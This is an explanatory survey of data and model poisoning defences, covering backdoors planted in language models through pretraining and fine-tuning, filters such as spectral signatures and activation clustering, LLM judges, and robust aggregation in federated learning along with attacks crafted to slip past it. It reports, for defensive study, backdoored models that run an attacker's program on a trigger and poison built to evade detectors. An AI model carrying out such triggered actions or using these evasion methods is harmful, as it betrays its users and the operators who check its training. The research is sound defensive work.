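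The share of poisoned examples affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. Training loss did not help find the backdoor, since four runs with almost identical losses had attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

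An attacker may need far fewer examples to bias a model than to make it take a harmful action. In *PoisonForge* (2026), ten fine-tuning examples were enough to bias a model's answers on a chosen task, with almost no effect on other tasks.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the pretraining text, then used clean data to train the models to run commands. The backdoor made a model run an attacker's program when a file path contained a particular company name. When 0.1% of the text was poisoned, the largest model (4 billion parameters) ran the program in at least one of 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test prompts. The figure was 51.9% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for the one with 0.6 billion.

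That 0.1% was roughly 500,000 documents, far more than in an attack with 250. In another test, with 2,500 documents and a rare string as the trigger, the model ran the program for only 1.4% of prompts. This was a single training run, but it shows that some of the backdoor can survive when very few documents are poisoned.

The poisoned documents were ordinary prose that stated the link between trigger and action as a fact, for example in a note about a software change. They worked better than imitation conversations that demonstrated the attack, and had no unusual format for a filter to detect. Poisoned models with 4 billion parameters scored 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

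For some other kinds of poisoning, the share does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured the general loss of quality in language models and found that it follows an approximate power law,

Δ ≈ C εᵃ,

where ε is the share of poison, Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, and C and a depend on the model and the stage of training. More clean data therefore protects against general damage but may do little against a backdoor. Dilution can even backfire, as researchers found for some fine-tuning data in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026).

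### Spectral signatures

Poisoned examples that look ordinary may still stand out in a neural network's activations, the internal numbers it computes from each input before giving an answer. If a trigger is a strong clue to the answer, training tends to amplify it, so examples with the trigger may have activations far from those of other examples.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, built a filter on this idea. It works as follows:

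1. Train the network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each label, record the activations R(x) of every example at a late layer, and calculate their average R̄.
3. Find the direction v in which the activations with that label vary most.
4. Give each example the score ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
5. Discard the examples with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

For example, suppose poisoned files labelled "benign" lie 10 units from the clean ones in one direction, and files within each group have a variance of 1 in that direction. In another direction, which separates games from printer drivers, the variance is 3. If 5% of the files are poisoned, the gap between the groups raises the variance in the first direction to 5.75. The filter chooses that direction, and a typical poisoned file scores about 90 while a typical clean one scores 0.25. If only 1% are poisoned, the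 variance in the first direction is 1.99, so the filter chooses the other direction and can miss the poison completely.

This weakness also appears in the proof. Tran and colleagues guarantee that the method can separate the two groups if

(distance between the group averages)² ≥ 6σ² / ε,

where ε is the poisoned share and σ² is the most that either group varies in any direction. The averages must be about 11σ apart when 5% of the examples are poisoned, but 77σ apart when 0.1% are. The filter can work at smaller distances, but without the guarantee.

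The original tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small images with 5,000 training examples in each of ten categories. A single altered pixel could serve as the trigger. With 250 poisoned images, the network gave the attacker's answer for about 90% of images with the trigger, while its accuracy on normal images stayed at 92% to 93%. The filter removed many, and often all, of the poisoned images, which brought the error rate on triggered images to within 1% of a clean network's. The same calculation did not work on the raw pixels.

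An operator has to guess the maximum number of poisoned examples, and the method discards one and a half times that number from every category. With a guess of 250, it would remove 375 images from each of the ten categories, or 3,750 in total. At least 3,500 of those would be clean, which is about 7% of the whole collection.

### Activation clustering

Activation clustering also uses the trained network, but groups the examples instead of scoring them. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) took the activations from the last hidden layer, separated them by label, and reduced them to a few numbers per example. They then used a standard algorithm to split the examples with each label into two clusters.

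The algorithm always produces two clusters, so the operator still has to decide whether one is poisoned. The simplest test is to compare their sizes. Clean examples usually split into roughly equal halves, so a small cluster may be poison. A slower test is to train another network without the suspect cluster and see how it classifies the removed examples. If it classifies most of the removed "speed limit" signs as stop signs, someone has probably changed their labels.

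In experiments on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, the method put more than 99% of the poison in a different cluster from the clean data. It needed no clean reference set and also worked when a category contained several natural groups. However, its second test, which uses a new network, depends on the poison having false labels. If an attacker submits harmless programs that contain a trigger, the new network will also classify them as benign.

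### Harder tests of both methods

Subtler attacks soon proved harder to detect. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned images had no visible trigger and carried labels that matched their appearance. The researchers hid 100 of them among 800 images and let the spectral method flag 135. Even with the search limited to the right category, the method found none of the poisoned images in most tests and almost half in its best test. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that clustering also separates poisoned from clean images poorly when the trigger is a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 image.

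A much newer comparison tested both methods on data for fine-tuning language models. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) prompted a language model to love a particular person, country or religion while giving short answers to ordinary questions. They deleted every answer that seemed to refer to that target and trained other models on the rest. Those models usually picked up the same preference.

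After filtering with spectral signatures, GPT-4.1 Mini named Ronald Reagan as its favourite in 78% of relevant answers, the same rate as when the researchers removed a random tenth of the data. The rate was 64% after activation clustering, 82% after SPECTRE and 68% after isolation forest, the last two being other filters that use similar internal representations.

This was an unusually hard test for such filters. They are designed to detect a poisoned minority, but every example in these data sets was poisoned. The filters also used representations of the text from a separate network, not from the model being trained. The result is therefore strong evidence against relying on filters to check a complete data set from a stranger, but weaker evidence against using them to catch a few bad examples in an otherwise clean stream.

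Newer filters can do much better on the attacks chosen for their tests. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for data that combine several types, such as images and text. The filter compares how examples rank on different features. Across 19 attack set-ups, it caught 98.4% of the poison on average and flagged 5.4% of the clean data. Three other filters caught 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4% of the poison. If an attack needed 250 poisoned examples to get through, a filter that caught 98.4% would force the attacker to submit about 15,600, which would make the attack much easier to notice. An attacker who designed the poison to evade the filter might need far fewer.

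Independent comparisons are scarce, partly because research software is hard to reuse. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 35 defences against various risks to machine learning and brought 11 of them into a common testing system. It found that the order in which an operator applies defences can change how well they work, so two filters that work well separately may not work well together.

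### Does later training erase a backdoor?

A continuously learning system might forget a backdoor. In the linear malware detector, clean files without the trigger never change the trigger's weight, but a neural network uses the same parameters for many purposes, so learning something new can disturb an old association. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024) found that ordinary backdoors faded in this way. It also introduced two that lasted, one of which is stored in the parts of the network that change least.

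Souly and colleagues continued training their English-to-German models on clean text for at least 1,700 more updates. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had spread out the poison earlier, but they tried only three arrangements and saw no clear pattern.

Two experiments from 2026 measured what was left after pretraining on poisoned text and then fine-tuning on clean examples:

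| Poison in pretraining | Model size | Effect before or early in clean training | Effect after clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments that favour one thing over another | 65 million | Preference up 18.6 points | Preference up 7.4 points |
| A rule to run a program when a path contains a company name | 4 billion | 92.0% of prompts | 92.7% of prompts |

The first row comes from *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. The second row comes from Hu and colleagues. They took the first figure after the first of three stages of clean training, because the model could not hold a conversation before then. In their experiments, larger models were more likely to have a working backdoor at the end.

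The difference may arise because everyday examples affect a general preference but rarely contain a specific trigger, so training on them does little to make the model unlearn it. In either case, an operator can't assume that clean updates will remove the poison.

Replay makes forgetting even less likely. If a replay memory holds 1,000 examples, 5 of them poisoned, and every update includes 32 random examples from it, the model sees a poisoned example about 160 times in 1,000 updates. Repeating the same five may teach the model less than 160 different ones would. The security company's nightly retraining is an extreme case, since every old file stays in the training set until somebody deletes it.

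Tim and Simi D argue that the danger is greatest in contrastive continual learning. This method trains a network to give similar examples similar activations and to keep different ones apart. It minimises

contrastive loss(new data + replay memory) + λ × distillation loss,

where the distillation loss is a penalty for changing how the network arranges what it already knows, and λ sets its strength. Suppose poisoned sensor readings that contain a trigger sit close to the readings of a healthy machine. The first term pulls them together again whenever they are replayed, and the second protects the arrangement from later change. A new fault with the same trigger may then also look healthy.

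The paper is a conceptual analysis without experiments, but in *Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS* (2026), researchers planted backdoors in continually learning anomaly detectors for networked devices. They blame replay too, along with methods that protect the parameters most important for old tasks. These devices rarely have room to store their full history, so an operator may have no old data to search after an attack.

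Tim and Simi D suggest checking the replay memory before each reuse, choosing old or untrusted examples less often, lowering λ, and occasionally resetting part of the network. The last three help the model forget poison, but it may also forget how to recognise a rare fault. Checking the memory avoids this only if the check can distinguish poison from examples of rare faults. This is harder with a small memory, because spectral signatures and clustering need enough examples to reveal a group.

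### Filtering text for fine-tuning

Early backdoors in language models often used a nonsense word as the trigger, which makes a sentence less fluent. A filter called ONION looks for words whose removal makes the text more fluent. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found that nearly all the attacks researchers had tested against this kind of standard defence still worked.

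A filter that flags text with high perplexity can miss fluent poison. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned training data that was supposed to improve a model's benchmark scores. At a false-positive rate of up to 5%, such a filter caught 2.80% of the poison for one benchmark and none of the poison whose trigger was a meaning instead of a fixed string. The poisoned text had lower perplexity than the clean text.

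They also tried flagging examples that still had a high loss after some training. The ROC AUC was between 0.000 and 0.029, where random guessing gives 0.5. The model had learned the poison so well that its loss on poisoned examples was almost always lower than on clean ones. Discarding the examples with the lowest loss would have worked very well here, but an operator doesn't know in advance whether to discard high-loss or low-loss examples, and easy clean examples also have low losses.

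Some operators ask another language model to judge each example. Draganov and colleagues compared this with a filter that looks for unusual word frequencies:

| Filter | Flagged in data with an inserted trigger word | Flagged in data with a hidden preference | Flagged in clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | 100% of the poison | 4.1% to 5.1% | 3.6% |
| Language model as judge | 100% of the poison | 0.1% to 1.2% | 7.8% |

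Both filters worked very well against the obvious trigger but were almost useless against the hidden preference. Even when the researchers told the judge exactly how the attack worked and what it promoted, it flagged at most 5.8% of the examples. When they had another model rewrite every answer, GPT-4.1 still named Catholicism as its favourite religion 44% of the time, compared with 64% after random removal.

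The success of the hidden-preference attack depended on the share of poisoned examples, not the number. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. Operators of mixed streams could therefore weaken this attack by capping each source's contribution, although a cap would do little against a backdoor that needs only a fixed number of examples.

Data from many contributors can be just as hard to check. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors for text and a language model as judge. Most versions found no poison, and the best had an F1 score of 37.8 out of 100. The poisoned examples were normal questions and answers on the right topic.

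### Filtering user feedback

Attackers can also poison a model through user feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes how one user's feedback can put false knowledge into a model shared by all users. This is a concern for systems such as Cursor's Composer. A positive rating contains no suspicious words for a filter to catch, so the operator has to check whether the answer deserved the rating and whether the account's ratings follow an odd pattern.

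A language model can be effective at detecting poisoned answers if it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In *Hail to the Thief* (2025), several parties shared answers during reinforcement learning, and some of the answers were poisoned. A language model judged each answer and cancelled the reward for any it considered malicious. In one text attack, it missed almost 86% of the poisoned answers when it gave its verdict immediately, but only 3.75% when it wrote out its reasoning first. In an attack on mathematics problems, the poison succeeded for the first 50 rounds despite the judge, and then the honest models unlearned it.

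These attacks put recognisable errors or malicious text into the answers. A judge would have more trouble detecting a false claim it can't verify, or a rating that rewards a correct answer because it mentions a certain brand. Reasoning about every item also takes more computation.

### Checking the model and its actions

When filters can't establish whether the data is clean, an operator can examine the trained model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a test that compares how fine-tuning changed a model's parameters with the changes in clean models. The test flagged every backdoored model in the experiments. At first it also flagged two of six clean models, because those two had been trained with a lower learning rate. Adjusting for the overall size of the changes removed both false alarms.

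A company that updates its model every night could run a similar test on each update, but it would need reference models it knows to be clean. It would also have to check for new false alarms whenever it changed its training settings.

Asking the model direct questions is simpler. Draganov and colleagues found that it raised suspicion in every test of a model with an ordinary hidden preference, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. It worked much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

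When a model acts on a user's behalf, the operator can also check each action before it happens. Pallakonda and colleagues used a small classifier to screen commands and a language model to review the most suspicious ones. Together they caught every malicious command and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. All the malicious commands were the same upload in different conversations, so the perfect detection rate is weak evidence that the defence would catch other attacks. The defence also works only when there is a harmful action to block, which isn't the case when a backdoored malware detector labels a malicious file benign, because that output looks the same as a correct one.

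## What protects a model when outsiders send it updates instead of data?

The filters described so far need access to the training examples. In federated learning, the operator never sees those examples, because the participants, called clients, send the server only model updates. Google has used this method to predict the next word in its Gboard keyboard, and Apple has used it for speech recognition in Siri. The security company could use it for customers who won't upload private programs but would let their own computers train on them.

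The server has to evaluate each update by its numerical values and its sender. Researchers have tested identity checks and anomaly detection together in this setting.

### One round of federated learning

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, break a round into three steps:

1. The server sends the current model to the clients.
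2. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back the result.
3. The server combines the results into a new shared model, and the next round begins.

The usual way to combine updates is a weighted average,

new model = old model + w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + wₙΔₙ,

where Δ is a client's update (its new parameters minus the old ones) and w is its share of the training data. If a client with 300 files wants to raise a parameter by 0.4 and a client with 100 files wants to lower it by 0.2, the parameter rises by 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.25.

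People use federated learning to keep data on clients' devices, so the server can't inspect the data behind an update. It can't reliably reconstruct the data from the update either, since a malicious client may not have trained on any. Such a client can send whatever numbers it chooses, an attack called model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the client's data, and the normal training program computes an update from them.

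Model poisoning gives the attacker more freedom than data poisoning does. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to either number is 0 or 1 whatever the data, but an attacker who controls the update can report a gradient of 1,000.

### Five ways to combine updates

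Suppose five customers' computers send updates for one parameter of the malware detector: 0.7, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and −10. The last is malicious. The four honest updates average 1.0, so a good rule for combining all five should give a result near 1.0.

| Rule | What the server does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Averages all five | −1.2 |
| Clipping | Shrinks any update larger than 1.5 to that size, then averages | 0.5 |
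| Median | Takes the middle value | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest, then averages the rest | 0.93 |
| Krum | Keeps only the update closest to its neighbours | 1.1 |

If updates are combined by taking their mean, the attacker can choose the result, for example by sending −19 to make it −3. *GuardFed* (2025) cites a proof that no linear combination of updates can tolerate even one malicious client.

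A real update contains thousands or millions of numbers, and clipping limits its overall length:

clipped Δ = Δ × min(1, τ / ‖Δ‖),

where τ is the maximum length. Clipping changes only the length, so a malicious update still points in the wrong direction. But with five clients and a limit of 1.5, no client can contribute more than 0.3 to the average.

The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean treat each parameter separately. The median needs most clients to be honest. The trimmed mean has to drop at least as many values at each end as there are malicious clients, and the server usually has to guess how many there are.

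Krum compares whole updates. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the n − c − 2 nearest other updates, where n is the number of clients and c is the assumed maximum number of malicious clients. It then keeps the update with the lowest total. With five clients and one attacker, it uses the two nearest updates. The update of 1.1 has a total of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, while −10 has a total of more than 235.

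Krum throws away every update except one, which lowers accuracy when clients have different kinds of data. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the rules on an image classifier with 1,000 clients and no attack. Accuracy was 86.6% with the mean, clipping or the trimmed mean, 84.2% with the median and only 46.9% with Krum. A variant called Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates that Krum ranks highest, reached 86.2%.

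FLTrust relies on a small, clean data set instead of an honest majority of clients. The server trains on this set to produce its own update, g₀, and gives each client's update g a trust score equal to the cosine of the angle between g and g₀, or 0 if the cosine is negative. It then rescales the clients' updates to the length of g₀ and averages them, using the trust scores as weights.

For example, suppose the server's update for two parameters is (3, 4). An honest client sends (4, 3), which gets a trust score of 0.96. An attacker sends (40, −20). The server gives this update a score of 0.18 and shrinks it to the same length as its own. The combined update is about (4.1, 2.2), whereas a plain average would have been (22, −8.5). The attacker keeps some influence because the malicious update points slightly in the direction of the server's update. The method also needs trusted data that resemble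 the clients' data.

### Attacks designed to pass the checks

A value of −10 is easy to reject, but in the five-client example, an attacker who knows that the server uses the trimmed mean can send 0.6 instead. The server then drops 0.6 and 1.2 and gets 0.93, the same result as with −10. The attacker does the same damage with an update that looks almost like an honest client's, and can repeat this for every parameter in every round.

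Fang and colleagues built attacks that use this principle. The attacker estimates whether each parameter would rise or fall without an attack, then pushes it the other way as far as the server's rule allows. Against Krum, the attacker starts with a large push and halves it until Krum would select the malicious update. The other malicious clients send nearly identical updates to give that update close neighbours.

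They tested this with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The table gives the error rates of a neural network that recognises handwritten digits.

| Rule | No attack | Random updates from malicious clients | Designed attack, attacker sees only malicious clients | Designed attack, attacker sees all clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
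| Median | 6% | 6% | 28% | 32% |

Random updates had almost no effect, so testing with them alone would have made all three rules look safe. The designed attack worked even though the researchers assumed the server knew exactly how many clients were malicious.

They also adapted Reject On Negative Impact to updates, discarding those that most increased the model's errors or its loss on a validation set. The version based on loss worked better, stopping the attacks designed for the trimmed mean but not those designed for Krum.

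### How many clients can an attacker control?

Shejwalkar and colleagues objected that few attackers could control a fifth of the clients in a large system. Gboard had about a billion installations, so controlling 25% of them, the share assumed in some earlier attacks, would mean compromising 250 million phones. They consider 0.01% of clients a realistic maximum for model poisoning, which requires breaking into each device, and 0.1% for data poisoning. For Gboard, 0.01% would still be 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million to buy at their estimate of $25 each, not counting the work of modifying the software.

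Large systems also select only a small fraction of clients in each round. If the server picks 50 at random and 0.01% of all clients are malicious, a malicious client takes part in about one round in 200. Between those rounds, updates from honest clients can undo the damage, much as clean examples do in a training stream.

With plain averaging, model poisoning by 0.01% of clients reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 82.9% on an image task and from 85.4% to 76.4% on shopping data. For handwritten characters, the paper reports the loss as 10 points in one place and about 2 in another. With clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, the loss was at most 1 point on all three tasks when a realistic share of clients was malicious. A 9-point loss would be too much for a malware detector, so these results support clipping much more than plain averaging.

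The researchers also ran an attack for 5,000 rounds in which 0.1% of clients were malicious. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and clipping lost less than 5 points. Clipping is attractive because it takes about as much computation as averaging, while Krum compares every pair of updates, or about 12.5 million pairs in a round with 5,000 clients.

These results depend on identity checks. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator already prevents fake accounts, and argue that an operator who can't should improve its checks on devices before using federated learning. If an attacker could register clients freely, the share of malicious clients might be far above 0.01%.

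They also depend on the number of clients. If the security company trained with ten partner firms, one malicious partner would be 10% of the clients and take part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning ineffective in small groups of organisations. They consider model poisoning unlikely there because members have contracts and professionally managed computers. An intruder who stayed in a partner's systems for weeks would be an exception.

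### Newer tests, including backdoors

Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only attacks that cause general errors. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared 17 defences against 15 attacks, including backdoors. The table shows results for handwritten digits, averaged over two training methods and over both similar and dissimilar client data.

| Rule | Accuracy under model poisoning | Success rate of targeted attacks through data |
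|---|---|---|
| Mean | 62.4% | 76.7% |
| Clipping | 77.9% | 75.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 69.2% |
| Median | 72.5% | 42.4% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 29.1% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 18.8% |

Clipping helped against general errors but had almost no effect on targeted attacks, which can succeed with updates of normal size. Krum did much better against targeted attacks than against model poisoning. FLTrust did best of these rules in both columns, but it had an advantage because its trusted data came from the same distribution as the clients' data.

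Filtering was harder when clients had dissimilar data. With one of the training methods, switching from similar to dissimilar data reduced accuracy under model poisoning from 72.6% to 39.8% for the trimmed mean, but only from 95.4% to 88.3% for FLTrust.

All clients took part in every round of that comparison. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, tested six backdoor attacks under more realistic conditions. Of their 100 clients, 1% to 10% were malicious, and the server picked 10 clients at random each round. A given client has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being picked five times in a row, so an attacker can't count on sending poison continuously.

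Several of the attacks worked almost every time under the usual laboratory conditions. Under the realistic conditions, several still worked well on images and text, but most did poorly on one of the two tabular data sets. On the other tabular data set, one attack succeeded at a particular share of malicious clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point, which an operator would notice. The server used plain averaging, so these tests show that random selection weakens backdoors without reliably stopping them, but not how much a filter would add.

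Chen and colleagues also listed 14 software platforms for federated learning. Only three offered a rule designed to resist poisoning, such as Krum, and most relied on simple averaging.

The attack in *XFED* (2026) targets systems with robust aggregation rules and does not require malicious clients to coordinate, which removes one practical obstacle to such attacks.

### Adding zero trust to federated learning

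Singh, Roy and So (2025), in *Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning for Secure IIoT Defense Systems*, combined attestation, trust scores and a filter on updates. The clients are industrial devices that learn to detect network attacks. Groups of devices report to local servers, called fog nodes, and a central cloud server combines the fog nodes' results.

Before each round, a device uses a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) to send its fog node a signed token showing what software it is running. The token also contains the time and a random number, so the fog node can reject old tokens. The device must also have a trust score of at least 0.6.

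The device then trains the shared model on its own traffic records. About 30% of these are altered copies that teach the model to cope with attempts to evade detection. The fog node tests each returned model on a shared validation set, using a method called SHAP to estimate how much each input feature contributes to the model's predictions. If φ is the resulting list of contributions and φ_ref is a reference list, the device's stability score is

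s = 1 − ‖φ − φ_ref‖ / (‖φ_ref‖ + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The fog node discards updates whose scores are more than two standard deviations below the average. It weights the rest by stability, accuracy and the square root of the amount of training data. If the combined model's accuracy has dropped too far, it restores the previous one.

The filter's result also affects future access. A new device starts with a trust score of 0.7 and gains 0.02 for each round with above-average stability. A failed attestation or a discarded update halves the score. The maximum score is 1, so a single discarded update always puts the device below 0.6 and into quarantine.

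A quarantined device has to pass five attestations in a row to return. These check its software but not its updates, so a device with approved software and poisoned data could return and try again. Some honest devices will also go into quarantine, because a threshold of two standard deviations can cause false alarms, as it can in ACORN-IDS.

Singh and colleagues tested the system on three public sets of network traffic, each with more than 2 million records. They divided the data among 100 simulated devices and gave each one only three types of traffic. The next table gives accuracy on one of the data sets when 30% of devices were malicious. FLAME is an earlier defence that groups updates by direction, clips them and adds noise.

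| Method | False labels | Manipulated updates |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 67.8% | 71.3% |
| Krum | 82.4% | 83.9% |
| FLTrust | 89.4% | 88.2% |
| FLAME | 90.1% | 89.7% |
| Zero-trust system | 93.2% | 91.7% |

When 20% of devices tried to plant a backdoor, it worked on 8.7% of inputs with the trigger, compared with 87.3% under plain averaging. The researchers then added each part of the system to plain averaging separately:

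| Parts used | Accuracy without poison | Accuracy with poison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 67.8% |
| Attestation | 94.3% | 68.1% |
| SHAP filter and weighting | 97.1% | 91.4% |
| Training on altered examples | 96.8% | 72.3% |
| All three | 97.8% | 93.2% |

Attestation alone raised accuracy under attack by only 0.3 points, well within the variation between runs. A validly attested device could still send a harmful update, because approved software will compute one from falsely labelled data. Nearly all the protection came from the SHAP filter, which by itself did only slightly better than FLAME.

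The comparison gave the attacker a fixed share of real devices, so it doesn't measure whether attestation keeps that share small by excluding fake ones, as it is meant to. In separate tests, the system blocked every attempt to impersonate a device or reuse an old token. If attestation also excludes devices with altered training software, attackers can only poison the training data, which is the weaker form of attack. The experiment can't confirm this because it used a software imitation of the security chip.

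The attackers in the main tests did not adapt to the filter, but in a further test the attacker chose updates that kept the SHAP contributions close to normal. This adaptive attack reduced accuracy by 12.3%, compared with 32.1% for an attacker without that restriction. The filter limited the adaptive attacker, but the damage was still much greater than the 4.6 points lost to false labels in the main test.

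Slow poisoning reduced accuracy by 7.3% over 50 rounds without being detected. Adding up the changes in SHAP contributions over time revealed it after about 20 rounds, but also raised more false alarms. When 40% of the devices were malicious and worked together, accuracy fell to 78.4% because they could shift the average that the filter uses to define normal.

The whole system made each round about twice as long. Attestation accounted for only 0.4 of the 28.2 seconds, so an operator could add it to another filter with little delay.

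### Hiding updates while still checking them

Clients in federated learning keep their data private, but their updates can reveal something about it. A server might use an update to work out whether a particular record was in the training set, or even to reconstruct part of the data. Secure aggregation prevents this by letting the server learn only the sum of the updates.

A common method hides each update with random numbers that cancel out when the updates are added. Suppose two clients have updates of 1.0 and 1.1 and secretly agree on the number 37. One sends 1.0 + 37 = 38 and the other sends 1.1 − 37 = −35.9. Neither message reveals an update, but they add up to 2.1, the correct total. With more clients, each pair agrees on its own number.

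This also hides poisoned updates. In the five-client example, the server would learn that the updates add up to −6 but not that one client sent −10. It couldn't calculate a median, run Krum or assign trust scores, because all of these need individual updates. It could ask clients to clip their own updates, but a malicious client wouldn't.

Seven of the 14 platforms that Chen and colleagues listed support secure aggregation. Two of those seven also offer Krum, but an operator can't use ordinary versions of both on the same updates.

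One way around the conflict is to require a zero-knowledge proof from each client, showing that its update is within the length limit without revealing the update. This makes clipping possible under secure aggregation, though proofs about millions of parameters take a lot of computation. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' realistic tests, clipping was enough against attacks meant to cause general errors, but it barely affected the targeted attacks in Zhang and colleagues' comparison.

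The server could also apply secure aggregation to small groups and compare the group totals. With 100 clients in ten groups, one attacker would spoil one total, which the server could ignore by taking the median of the ten. But six attackers in different groups would spoil most of the totals, despite being only 6% of the clients. Smaller groups reduce this problem but give each client less privacy. Bucketing, a related grouping method designed for dissimilar data, had the lowest accuracy under model poisoning in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, at 38.5% on handwritten digits.

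Another option is local differential privacy, in which each client adds random noise to its update before sending it. The server can then see and filter individual updates, but the noise makes honest updates vary more, so poisoned ones are harder to detect. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) describes attacks that follow the privacy rules and evade robust aggregation, either preventing the model from converging or greatly reducing its accuracy.

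Servers can also check updates that their operators can't read. Several servers run by different organisations can each hold a piece of every update that is meaningless on its own, and calculate distances or medians together. The updates stay private as long as the servers don't all collude. Checking updates this way requires much more computation and communication than adding them up.

A secure enclave is usually faster. Before sending anything, clients check the enclave's attestation that it is running the approved program. They encrypt their updates so that only the enclave can open them. The enclave then runs the filter, releases the combined update and deletes the rest. Clients have to trust the hardware's maker, and anyone who finds a way to read the enclave's memory can see every update.
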